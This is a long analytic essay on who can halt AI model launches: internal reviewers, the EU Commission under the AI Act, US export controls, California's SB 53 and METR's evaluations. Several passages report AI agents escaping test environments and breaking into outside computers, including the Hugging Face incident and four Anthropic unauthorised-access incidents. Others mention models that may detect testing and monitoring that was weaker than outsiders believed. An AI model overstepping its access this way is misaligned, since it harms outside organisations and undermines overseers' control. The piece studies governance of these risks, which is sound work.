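A data protection officer can safely object to a company's plans but cannot stop them. The officer advises the company and monitors whether it complies with the law. The company must ask for the officer's advice when it assesses the effects of a risky new use of personal data, but it can reject that advice.

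The power to refuse belongs to the public regulator, which can temporarily or permanently ban a company from processing personal data. If the company's own assessment finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the regulator before starting. The regulator then has eight weeks to give written advice, or up to fourteen in complex cases. The officer is the regulator's contact inside the company, so managers who reject the officer's advice know that the regulator may examine the question next and could ban the project. That probably gives the advice more weight, although it depends on how closely the regulator is watching.

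### What makes a refusal hold

Review boards have the strongest power of the four because a project needs their approval to start. Evidence about a new danger is usually incomplete, and under this rule the project waits until the reviewer is satisfied. If the reviewer had to prove harm to stop the project, the missing evidence would instead favor going ahead, as it did on the night before the Challenger launch.

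A legal duty keeps the default in place when it becomes inconvenient. A university cannot repeal section 46.112 to let an experiment go ahead, and Hegseth could not abolish the test director's report by memo. The duty also gives managers their own reason to respect a refusal, because their institution could lose its funding or face an investigation if they overrode one.

The power to grant waivers should belong to someone with no schedule to meet. Most rules need exceptions, and whoever grants them controls how strict the rule is in practice. NASA's written launch constraint on the O-rings was strict, but the manager who could waive it also had to deliver boosters on time. The Columbia investigators wanted to separate those two jobs completely. NASA separated them at the lower levels, but the administrator is still responsible for both.

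None of these features guarantees a good review. The Pentagon's test office kept its legal powers while losing half its staff, and the office that oversees review boards may have lost three-quarters of its staff. Cutting a budget is much easier than changing a law, and it attracts less attention. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a similar weakness because it has no known staff of its own.

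### Robinson's argument for borrowing from other fields

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that the company relied too heavily on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear.

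Robinson thinks AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", so that one human error doesn't lead to disaster. He believes a major loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a single meltdown, so he says the companies need "something much closer to perfection the first time" (*AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). He also thinks they could learn how to achieve this from people outside the industry, writing that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

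OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. Constantin reports that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

The record supports part of OpenAI's reply. The company had just paused its most capable models for 11 days and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. But it paused after an agent had reached the internet, which is the pattern Robinson objects to. Better monitoring speeds up the response to a failure, whereas Robinson wants more planning before anything can fail. OpenAI also does not say who inside the company can refuse.

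Robinson's argument, as the press reports it, is about pace and culture. He does not describe managers overruling a particular objection, and redundancy is not the same as a veto. But the industries he admires give people close to the danger the power to refuse. A US airline flight cannot leave unless both the captain and a dispatcher on the ground agree that it is safe. Operators in a nuclear plant's control room can shut down the reactor without asking the company's executives.

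### The objection that AI has no settled standards

The comparison is obviously flawed because nobody has a reliable, standard test for whether a new model will behave well after release, particularly if it can tell when people are testing it. Nuclear engineers and airlines know most of the ways their machines fail and have detailed standards for preventing those failures. A dispatcher signing for a flight can check the fuel and the weather against fixed limits, but a safety chief who had to sign for Alder in the same way would not know what to check.

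Robinson partly accepts this. Mint reports that he wants AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and that he wants new science, before anyone builds much more capable systems, to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. Nuclear power and aviation also developed many of their standards by investigating accidents. If Robinson is right that AI companies cannot risk learning that way, they will have to develop standards without the evidence those industries had.

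Review boards, however, show that a refusal can bind without precise standards. Their main test is whether the risks to subjects are "reasonable" in relation to the expected benefits, which is no more exact than OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Yet a hospital's board can stop a study, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a release, because only the board's approval is compulsory. But imprecise standards mean that two competent boards may disagree about the same study, and outsiders will struggle to tell which was right.

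Some of these rules would be easy to copy. Alder's developer could match section 46.112 by adopting Rule B without the board committee's power to override. It could also require fresh approval for every significant change to the model. OpenAI's compulsory safety cases already prevent some of its research jobs from running without approval. But like Rule B, these rules would last only if a law or contract required them.

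An AI developer would have difficulty finding reviewers with no stake in a launch, because its senior staff usually own shares in the company. A successful launch makes them richer even if they have no launch date of their own to meet. Separate funding for reviewers, as at NASA, would help only if their pay did not depend on the company's value.

AI developers may be unable to get the kind of consent that drug trials and spaceflight involve. A volunteer can refuse to join a trial, and an astronaut can refuse to fly. But if Alder helped someone attack a hospital's computers, the patients would bear much of the risk without having been asked.

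## What outside authorities can do that internal reviewers cannot

An AI developer's safety team does not answer to the people its models might harm, but public authorities can act on those people's behalf. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model even if its chief executive, board and safety team all want to keep it in use. An attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own safety policy. Outside evaluators such as METR have no legal power and depend on companies to give them access, but they can publish judgements that do not come from a company's own staff.

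### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could not enforce them. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

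The Commission's AI Office handles these cases. Its procedure runs from informal talks to penalties:

1. The office discusses its concerns with the company. The European Commission calls these technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice".
2. If the talks don't settle the matter, the Commission can formally request documents and information. It can fine a company just for refusing, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out.
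3. If the documents leave questions open, or the office suspects a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and test it. It can appoint outside experts to help.
4. The Commission can require the company to meet its duties or reduce a risk. The company may offer its own commitments first, and the Commission can make those legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*
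5. In serious cases, the Commission can have the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
6. It can fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

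The Commission's power to withdraw a model is harder to get around than any internal veto, because a chief executive cannot replace the Commission or rewrite the Act. But the Act does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. Alder would launch on schedule unless the Commission had already intervened, and the Commission would probably not know about a flaw that testers had found ten days before the launch. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice send the AI Office a report on each new model, but the report is not due until launch.

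The Commission has also signalled that it will use its new powers sparingly. It told companies that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the dialogues would continue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the AI Office also said the dialogues might intensify. Dialogue can fix a problem faster than a formal case, and a company may be franker if it isn't preparing to defend itself. Until the Commission moves to the later steps, though, the company can refuse its suggestions, much as a chief executive can refuse the Safety Advisory Group's.

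### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first big test of these powers concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' computers during testing in the summer. On 9 October the EU's commissioner for digital technology, Henna Virkkunen, called a meeting of the scientific experts who advise the AI Office, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. On the experts' advice, the office asked both companies about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

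The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and had their replies by 24 November. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments since.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, although the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. The inquiry had therefore reached the second step of the procedure, and the Commission had not penalised anyone.

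The two companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover what happened. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this means the Commission can't act on the incidents. A Commission official answered that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico notes that this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

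The Commission has another argument, which does not depend on the escape. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that arise from developing them, as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would be more useful for prevention, because a duty to assess risks applies before a test begins. On the official's reading, the Act applies to a test only once an agent has escaped and done damage. But the companies could reply that Article 55 protects the public only from models on the market, not from unreleased research models. Until a court decides, the EU's power is least certain over testing and internal deployment, where OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) also has its weakest authority.

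The inquiry is also slow, with nearly five months passing between the Hugging Face break-in and the reports that the Commission was ready to open a case. AI developers often release their next major model sooner than that, so an order to withdraw a model after a full investigation might come after the developer had already replaced it. A fine, or a binding commitment about how the company runs its tests, would still affect the next model.

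### How Washington withdrew two models

The US government has acted much faster, under a law that Congress did not write for AI safety.

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. It set up a clearinghouse where companies and the government would work together on software flaws, and called for a "voluntary framework" that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a website on national security law, argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without a new act of Congress or existing authority, and the order cites no such authority.

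Within days, the Commerce Department used its power over exports instead. On 12 June it sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department uses these letters to tell individual companies that they need a licence for specific exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models, or to provide them to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The law firm describes the use of export controls on access to AI models as unprecedented.

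Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, only that month. Anthropic said the order covered only people who were not US nationals. The company probably withdrew the models from Americans as well because an online service cannot quickly check every customer's nationality.

Officials relaxed the order in stages. In late June they let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations, according to a Reuters report carried by Aaj TV (*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). On 30 June Anthropic said the department had lifted the controls on both models, and by 1 July the company had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

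The Commerce Department stopped a commercial Anthropic model that was already in use, within a day and against the company's wishes. No internal review body is publicly known to have done anything comparable. The order also covered some internal deployment, because it applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. The EU's powers may not cover internal deployment before a release, and the clearest parts of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general do not.

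It is much harder to say whether the order made anyone safer. Reuters reported that the US government was worried that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish its letter. Nor did it publish its evidence about these two models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear what had persuaded officials to lift the controls. Anthropic may have fixed a serious weakness in those 18 days, or the department may have decided that the danger had never justified the order.

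### Licensing without published criteria

Next, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted organisations. OpenAI cooperated but said that this should not become the long-term norm, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm.

Critics with quite different politics concluded that the US now had a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the administration's framework as voluntary "in name only". Officials reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it, and The Information reported in November that they were still refusing to release details.

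The critics' best argument is that the rules are missing. A developer cannot design a model to meet a standard it has never seen, and a court or a journalist cannot check whether officials applied the same standard to two companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", made case by case. Other government departments did not review the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

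Anthropic would also have had trouble challenging the order in court, and negotiation was faster and probably safer. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's export decisions from the law people normally use to sue federal agencies, so the company would have needed a harder claim, such as that the order was unconstitutional.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that officials weren't very frightened of the model and wanted to punish Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the administration over military uses of Claude. It calls the arrangement an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". The suspicion is understandable, but the evidence is mixed. The government lifted the controls in less than three weeks and also asked OpenAI for a limited release, which suggests a wider concern about powerful models. If the government had published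 criteria, officials could have answered the accusation by citing the rule they had applied.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy and discretion. Officials may learn of a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, and a detailed public account of it could help an attacker. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block a release, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for such a power that same month. But a government can publish its procedure while keeping its intelligence secret. The EU's six steps set out who decides, when a company can respond and where it can appeal, without revealing how to misuse a model.

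RANE objects that restrictions like these slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals. Any effective halt has this drawback, including one that a company's own safety team orders. The drawback is greater if companies can't predict when the government will act, because they may then delay harmless models as well.

### Laws that enforce a company's own policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a less direct approach by letting companies make the main choices about safeguards and letting the state punish them if they break their commitments. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general already did this for one company, but SB 53 applies to every frontier model developer with annual revenue above $500 million.

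Such a developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send that office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The California Legislature exempted these reports and summaries from the state's public records law, so companies can be more candid, but outsiders cannot read them. The AI law also protects employees who report dangers.

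The summaries are an advance, since internal deployment is the stage outsiders know least about. However, they contain the developer's own account of the risks, and the law does not let the emergency office veto internal use of a model it considers dangerous.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, by seeking a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company with annual sales of $30 billion takes in that much in less than 20 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $900 million. A developer that wants to beat a rival to market will not change its plans because of a $1 million penalty, but it may care a lot about a public finding that it broke its safety promises.

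The attorney general's office also needs people who can read a technical safety report and see what is missing. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver et al., 2025) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, repeat violations can cost up to $3 million, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The version that state lawmakers passed in June 2025 went further by forbidding developers to release models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law, and the final text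 omits this ban, so neither state can refuse a release under these laws.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

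OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The company said it had tried to clarify its intention in the model's safety report. According to that report, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

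OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but it explained its rule in the same document that announced the release, when it had the most to gain from a lenient reading. An internal reviewer who disagreed would have had to take the matter to the chief executive. Under SB 53, the attorney general can ask a judge to decide what the published rule required.

As of early December, ten months after the complaint, Bonta does not appear to have announced any action on it. That doesn't clear OpenAI, because the attorney general can investigate in private or prioritize other cases. In September, The Midas Project made further allegations about newer models, and those also have no known outcome. So far, SB 53 has made it easier to accuse a company of breaking its promises, but nobody has shown that the company will face consequences.

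### Why companies may promise less

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute also shows how a law can discourage companies from making promises. When OpenAI wrote the disputed passage in April 2025, breaking it would have been embarrassing but probably not illegal. Since January 2026, breaking it could lead to a court penalty. OpenAI's lawyers could now advise the company to provide the safeguards every time, to state the exception clearly, or to replace the requirement with a statement that OpenAI "may consider" such safeguards. The third choice is the cheapest, and it would leave both the safety team and the attorney general with nothing to enforce.

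A company can also write a separate document to comply with the law, as OpenAI did with its Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic did with its compliance framework of December 2025. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts an exchange in which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic for this. Calvin said the compliance framework was weaker than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and had no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Zvi, Amodei defended both the framework and the February 2026 changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility.

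Amodei has a point, because a company that fears a lawsuit over every outdated sentence will put less in writing. But under this arrangement, nobody may be able to enforce the company's more ambitious policy, and the enforceable one may promise little. Zvi goes further and argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nothing in the current version of Anthropic's main policy is a commitment.

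It is unclear how much SB 53 contributed to this. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, which fits the theory. But its chief science officer, Kaplan, blamed competition, and a company worried about rivals might have made the same change without any law.

Lawmakers can limit the problem by setting minimum requirements for every framework. SB 53 sets some. A framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and the developer must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. But the law does not set a limit on acceptable risk or require developers to give any reviewer a veto, so a developer that published and followed Alder's Rule A could comply.

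### What METR could see at Anthropic

Outside evaluators cannot punish anyone, but they can examine evidence that companies would never publish. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are the best example.

In the spring, METR examined part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. When it published its reviews in May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report. An evaluator that can publish its findings can therefore get a company to correct its argument, even though the company remains free to release the model.

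METR's next review covered the section of the August report on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions in response to its comments.

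Their best guess, published on 20 October, was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have believed, based on examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version and that outsiders could not have seen.

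Anthropic had meanwhile announced better terms for independent evaluators. It shared the internal report and extensive private data with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could now tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It also thought that in July Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

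An internal safety team might have reached the same view and lost the argument in private. METR could state that view publicly, but it could not declare that the models had crossed the threshold or make Anthropic act as if they had. Anthropic also writes the thresholds, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among its policy changes.

The request for evidence had a more concrete effect, leading Anthropic's own staff to discover an incident they had missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity for unauthorised access to outside systems, and reported three incidents in July. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, an outside organisation, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent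 cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

Giving outsiders access to models also carries risk. All four incidents happened in tests built by an outside partner, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

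Turning evaluators like METR into inspectors with the power to stop a model would be difficult. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could check and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Inspectors could still be given this power, since hospital review boards manage with a vague standard. But their decisions would often rest on personal judgement, and companies would want somewhere to appeal.

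### Internal review and legal authority compared

The table leaves out METR, which needs the company's agreement for access and has no power to sanction the company. The internal review column describes the usual position at an AI developer.

| | Internal review | European Commission (AI Act) | US Commerce Department (export controls) | California attorney general (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Company policy, a board resolution or a contract | EU law | Federal law on exports | State law, applied to the company's own framework |
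| Access to information | Early and detailed, but executives may control what reaches the board | Can demand documents and test the model | Not disclosed for the June order | Published documents, complaints and investigations |
| Speed | Seconds to days, once somebody decides to act | Nearly five months from the Hugging Face break-in without a formal case | Anthropic withdrew the models on the day of the order | No announced action ten months after the first complaint |
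| Sanction | Discipline or dismissal, if the rules provide for it | Withdrawal of the model; fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher | Loss of the right to provide the model to foreigners; fines or prison for deliberate violations | Up to $1 million per violation, with no power to withdraw a model |
| Right of appeal | To the chief executive or the board | A reply to the preliminary findings, then the EU's courts | Talks with the department; very limited review in court | A court decides whether to impose the penalty |
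| Route of override | The chief executive rejects the advice, or directors change the rule or the reviewers | The Commission accepts weaker commitments, or lawmakers amend the Act | The administration lifts the order, without having to publish reasons | The company weakens its framework, or Congress overrides state law |

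## Whether safety reviewers should have a veto

Outside authorities often act only after a model is in use, so someone inside the company has to decide whether to delay a launch. Whether that should be a safety reviewer depends heavily on who loses out if the launch is delayed and who is harmed if it happens too early.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose the three-week repair to Alder would cost its developer $200 million. If the company launches without the repair, there is some probability, p, that criminals will use the flaw to cause $50 billion of damage. Someone who weighs all of the harm should halt the launch when the expected damage exceeds the cost of the delay:

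p × $50 billion > $200 million, so p > 0.4 per cent

Most of the damage would fall on hospitals, other businesses and their customers. If the company itself would bear a tenth of it, or $5 billion, a halt saves the company money only at a much higher probability:

p × $5 billion > $200 million, so p > 4 per cent

The head of safety estimates p at 1 per cent, and the chief executive accepts the estimate.

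| | Weighing all the harm | Weighing the company's share |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage at 1 per cent | $500 million | $50 million |
| Cost of the delay | $200 million | $200 million |
| Probability that justifies a halt | Above 0.4 per cent | Above 4 per cent |
| Decision | Halt | Launch |

The chief executive overrides the head of safety, although neither has misjudged the evidence. They would have the same disagreement at any probability between 0.4 and 4 per cent, so more testing would help only if it moved the estimate outside that range.

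The example assumes that a delay removes the whole risk. If the repair removed only half of it, both thresholds would double, to 0.8 and 8 per cent. The example also assumes that both people accept the same estimate. Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe this precisely, so a chief executive who wants to launch can easily settle on 0.3 per cent, which makes a conflict of interest look like a technical disagreement.

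A veto could close the gap between the two thresholds, and so could making the company pay for more of the harm. If Alder's developer had to pay for half of the damage, its threshold would fall to 0.8 per cent and its chief executive would choose to wait. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with new safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). But a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so liability is least effective against the largest disasters.

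### The case for a veto

A veto would give the decision to safety reviewers, who have less reason to ignore the other $45 billion of damage. The critique of OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework proposed giving a veto to every group in the review process.

Supporters of a veto can point to commercial pressure. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleged that the cause was a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A veto would not have stopped the test on 27 June, because OpenAI's responders advised that it could continue. But if Bonta is right about the culture, that culture may have influenced their advice.

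Executives also have selfish reasons to be careful. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next leading model from November to January. InfoCom reports that the company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that Amodei denied a security incident had caused the delay.

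Anthropic's decision is good evidence that a company's leaders will sometimes accept a delay of six weeks or more without an outside order. But a veto is meant for times when leaders don't want to wait. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment.

Some critics doubt that any internal arrangement can withstand financial pressure. In a 2024 open letter, current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They did not think "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change this, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. This objection is persuasive against a veto that directors can repeal, but much weaker against one the law requires.

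### The case against a veto

The most obvious drawback is false alarms. If the reviewers are right that each launch they halt has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, then on average 99 out of 100 halts will delay a launch that would have caused none. Those 100 halts would cost $20 billion and prevent, on average, one disaster costing $50 billion. They would be worth it for society, but the company would see 99 apparently pointless delays.

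The result changes if the reviewers are too pessimistic. If the true probability is 0.1 per cent, the same 100 halts still cost $20 billion but prevent only $5 billion of expected harm. A reviewer also has a personal reason to refuse too often, since people will blame the reviewer for a disaster but may never notice the benefits lost to a delay. Nobody has a long enough record of AI catastrophes to check the accuracy of reviewers' estimates. This uncertainty is a good reason to let someone reconsider a refusal, though not necessarily the executive who wants to launch.

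Kaplan's argument for weakening Anthropic's promise to pause also applies to a veto, since a careful company that stops may lose ground to less careful rivals. Suppose that delaying Alder removes its 1 per cent risk but sends customers to a rival's less secure model, which adds a risk of 0.7 per cent. The delay then reduces the total risk by only 0.3 percentage points, which is not enough to justify the $200 million. But this argument holds only if the delay causes the extra risk. If the rival would have launched the same model to the same customers anyway, its launch is no reason for Alder's developer to skip the repair.

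Amodei supports slowing AI development but opposes stopping it altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the most powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as calling a stop "both infeasible and undesirable". The argument about authoritarian states applies more strongly to long pauses than to three-week repairs.

A veto might also blur responsibility. Product managers may search less carefully for dangers if they expect a reviewer to catch them, and a chief executive can answer criticism by saying that the reviewer approved the deployment. TNW (2026) reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, has argued for embedding safety work within research, which could encourage the people who build a model to treat its safety as their job.

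This problem has a fairly simple solution. A US airline's captain and dispatcher are both responsible for a decision to fly, and either can refuse. Alder's developer could likewise make the chief executive responsible for every launch and the head of safety responsible for the accuracy of the review. A launch would then need the head of safety's approval, but that approval would not excuse the chief executive if the launch went wrong.

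Reviewers may approve more readily if their only alternative is a veto. A head of safety who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of disaster may hesitate to cancel a launch that hundreds of colleagues have worked on. This may be why OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has delayed models more often by asking for information than by formally requesting a delay, though the information may have settled most of its concerns. Still, a reviewer with a veto should also have smaller powers, such as ordering one more week of tests.

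### Shared rules and coordinated pauses

OpenAI proposes a different response to commercial pressure, making rivals wait too. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards that would require developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before their models passed agreed levels of capability.

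They used the example of OpenAI's September pause, in which the company accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other developers applied similar standards. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) summarises the argument that common standards would let a company be careful without losing ground to its rivals.

In the invented example, suppose $160 million of the $200 million cost of delay comes from sales that Alder's developer would lose to rivals. If the rivals had to meet the same standard before selling similar models, the cost might fall to $40 million and the company's threshold to 0.8 per cent. The chief executive, who accepts the estimate of 1 per cent, would then choose to wait, and the head of safety would not need a veto.

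But somebody has to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI proposes to rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that labs' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits, so a company could still overrule its own reviewers on whether the shared rule applied.

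In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. He proposes that government agencies or licensed outside testers examine models, and that the law allow someone to block training or deployment if capabilities pass certain limits without matching safeguards. InfoCom reports that Amodei thinks even one company abandoning voluntary commitments could endanger the public. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) describes the essay as a warning against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

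The plan has opponents on both sides. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that it met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". President Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American companies and help China catch up. Representative Greg Casar thinks that slowing down is not enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

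Companies and their employees had already discussed coordinated pauses for months:

- In June, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could slow development when necessary. Anthropic had asked for an option to pause a few days earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026).
- In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems.
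- In September, Altman said companies could start without new laws or an exemption from antitrust law, which normally restricts agreements between competitors. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that he mainly wanted governments' help with international coordination.
- Around the beginning of October, executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary safety pledge after meeting Trump. He called it "morally binding", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

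The published accounts of these proposals do not describe a right for a company's own reviewers to trigger a shared pause. This right would be useful because reviewers are likely to see the first warning signs. But if a rival's reviewer raised an alarm, companies would probably want outside confirmation before stopping work.

### Designs between advice and a veto

Alder's developer could also strengthen its reviewers without giving any of them a permanent veto. The table shows how four designs would handle the flaw that testers found ten days before launch.

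| Design | What happens to Alder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time-limited halt | The head of safety holds the launch for up to 30 days, enough time for the three-week repair | The chief executive can launch after 30 days even if the repair has failed |
| Override only with written reasons to the board | The chief executive can launch after sending the board the objection and a reply | Directors may share the chief executive's priorities or read the papers too late |
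| Default of no | The launch waits until the head of safety approves it or a board committee overrules the refusal | A slow reviewer can block a launch by doing nothing |
| Automatic disclosure of overrides | The chief executive can launch, but a regulator or the public learns about the objection | Executives may press reviewers not to object formally |

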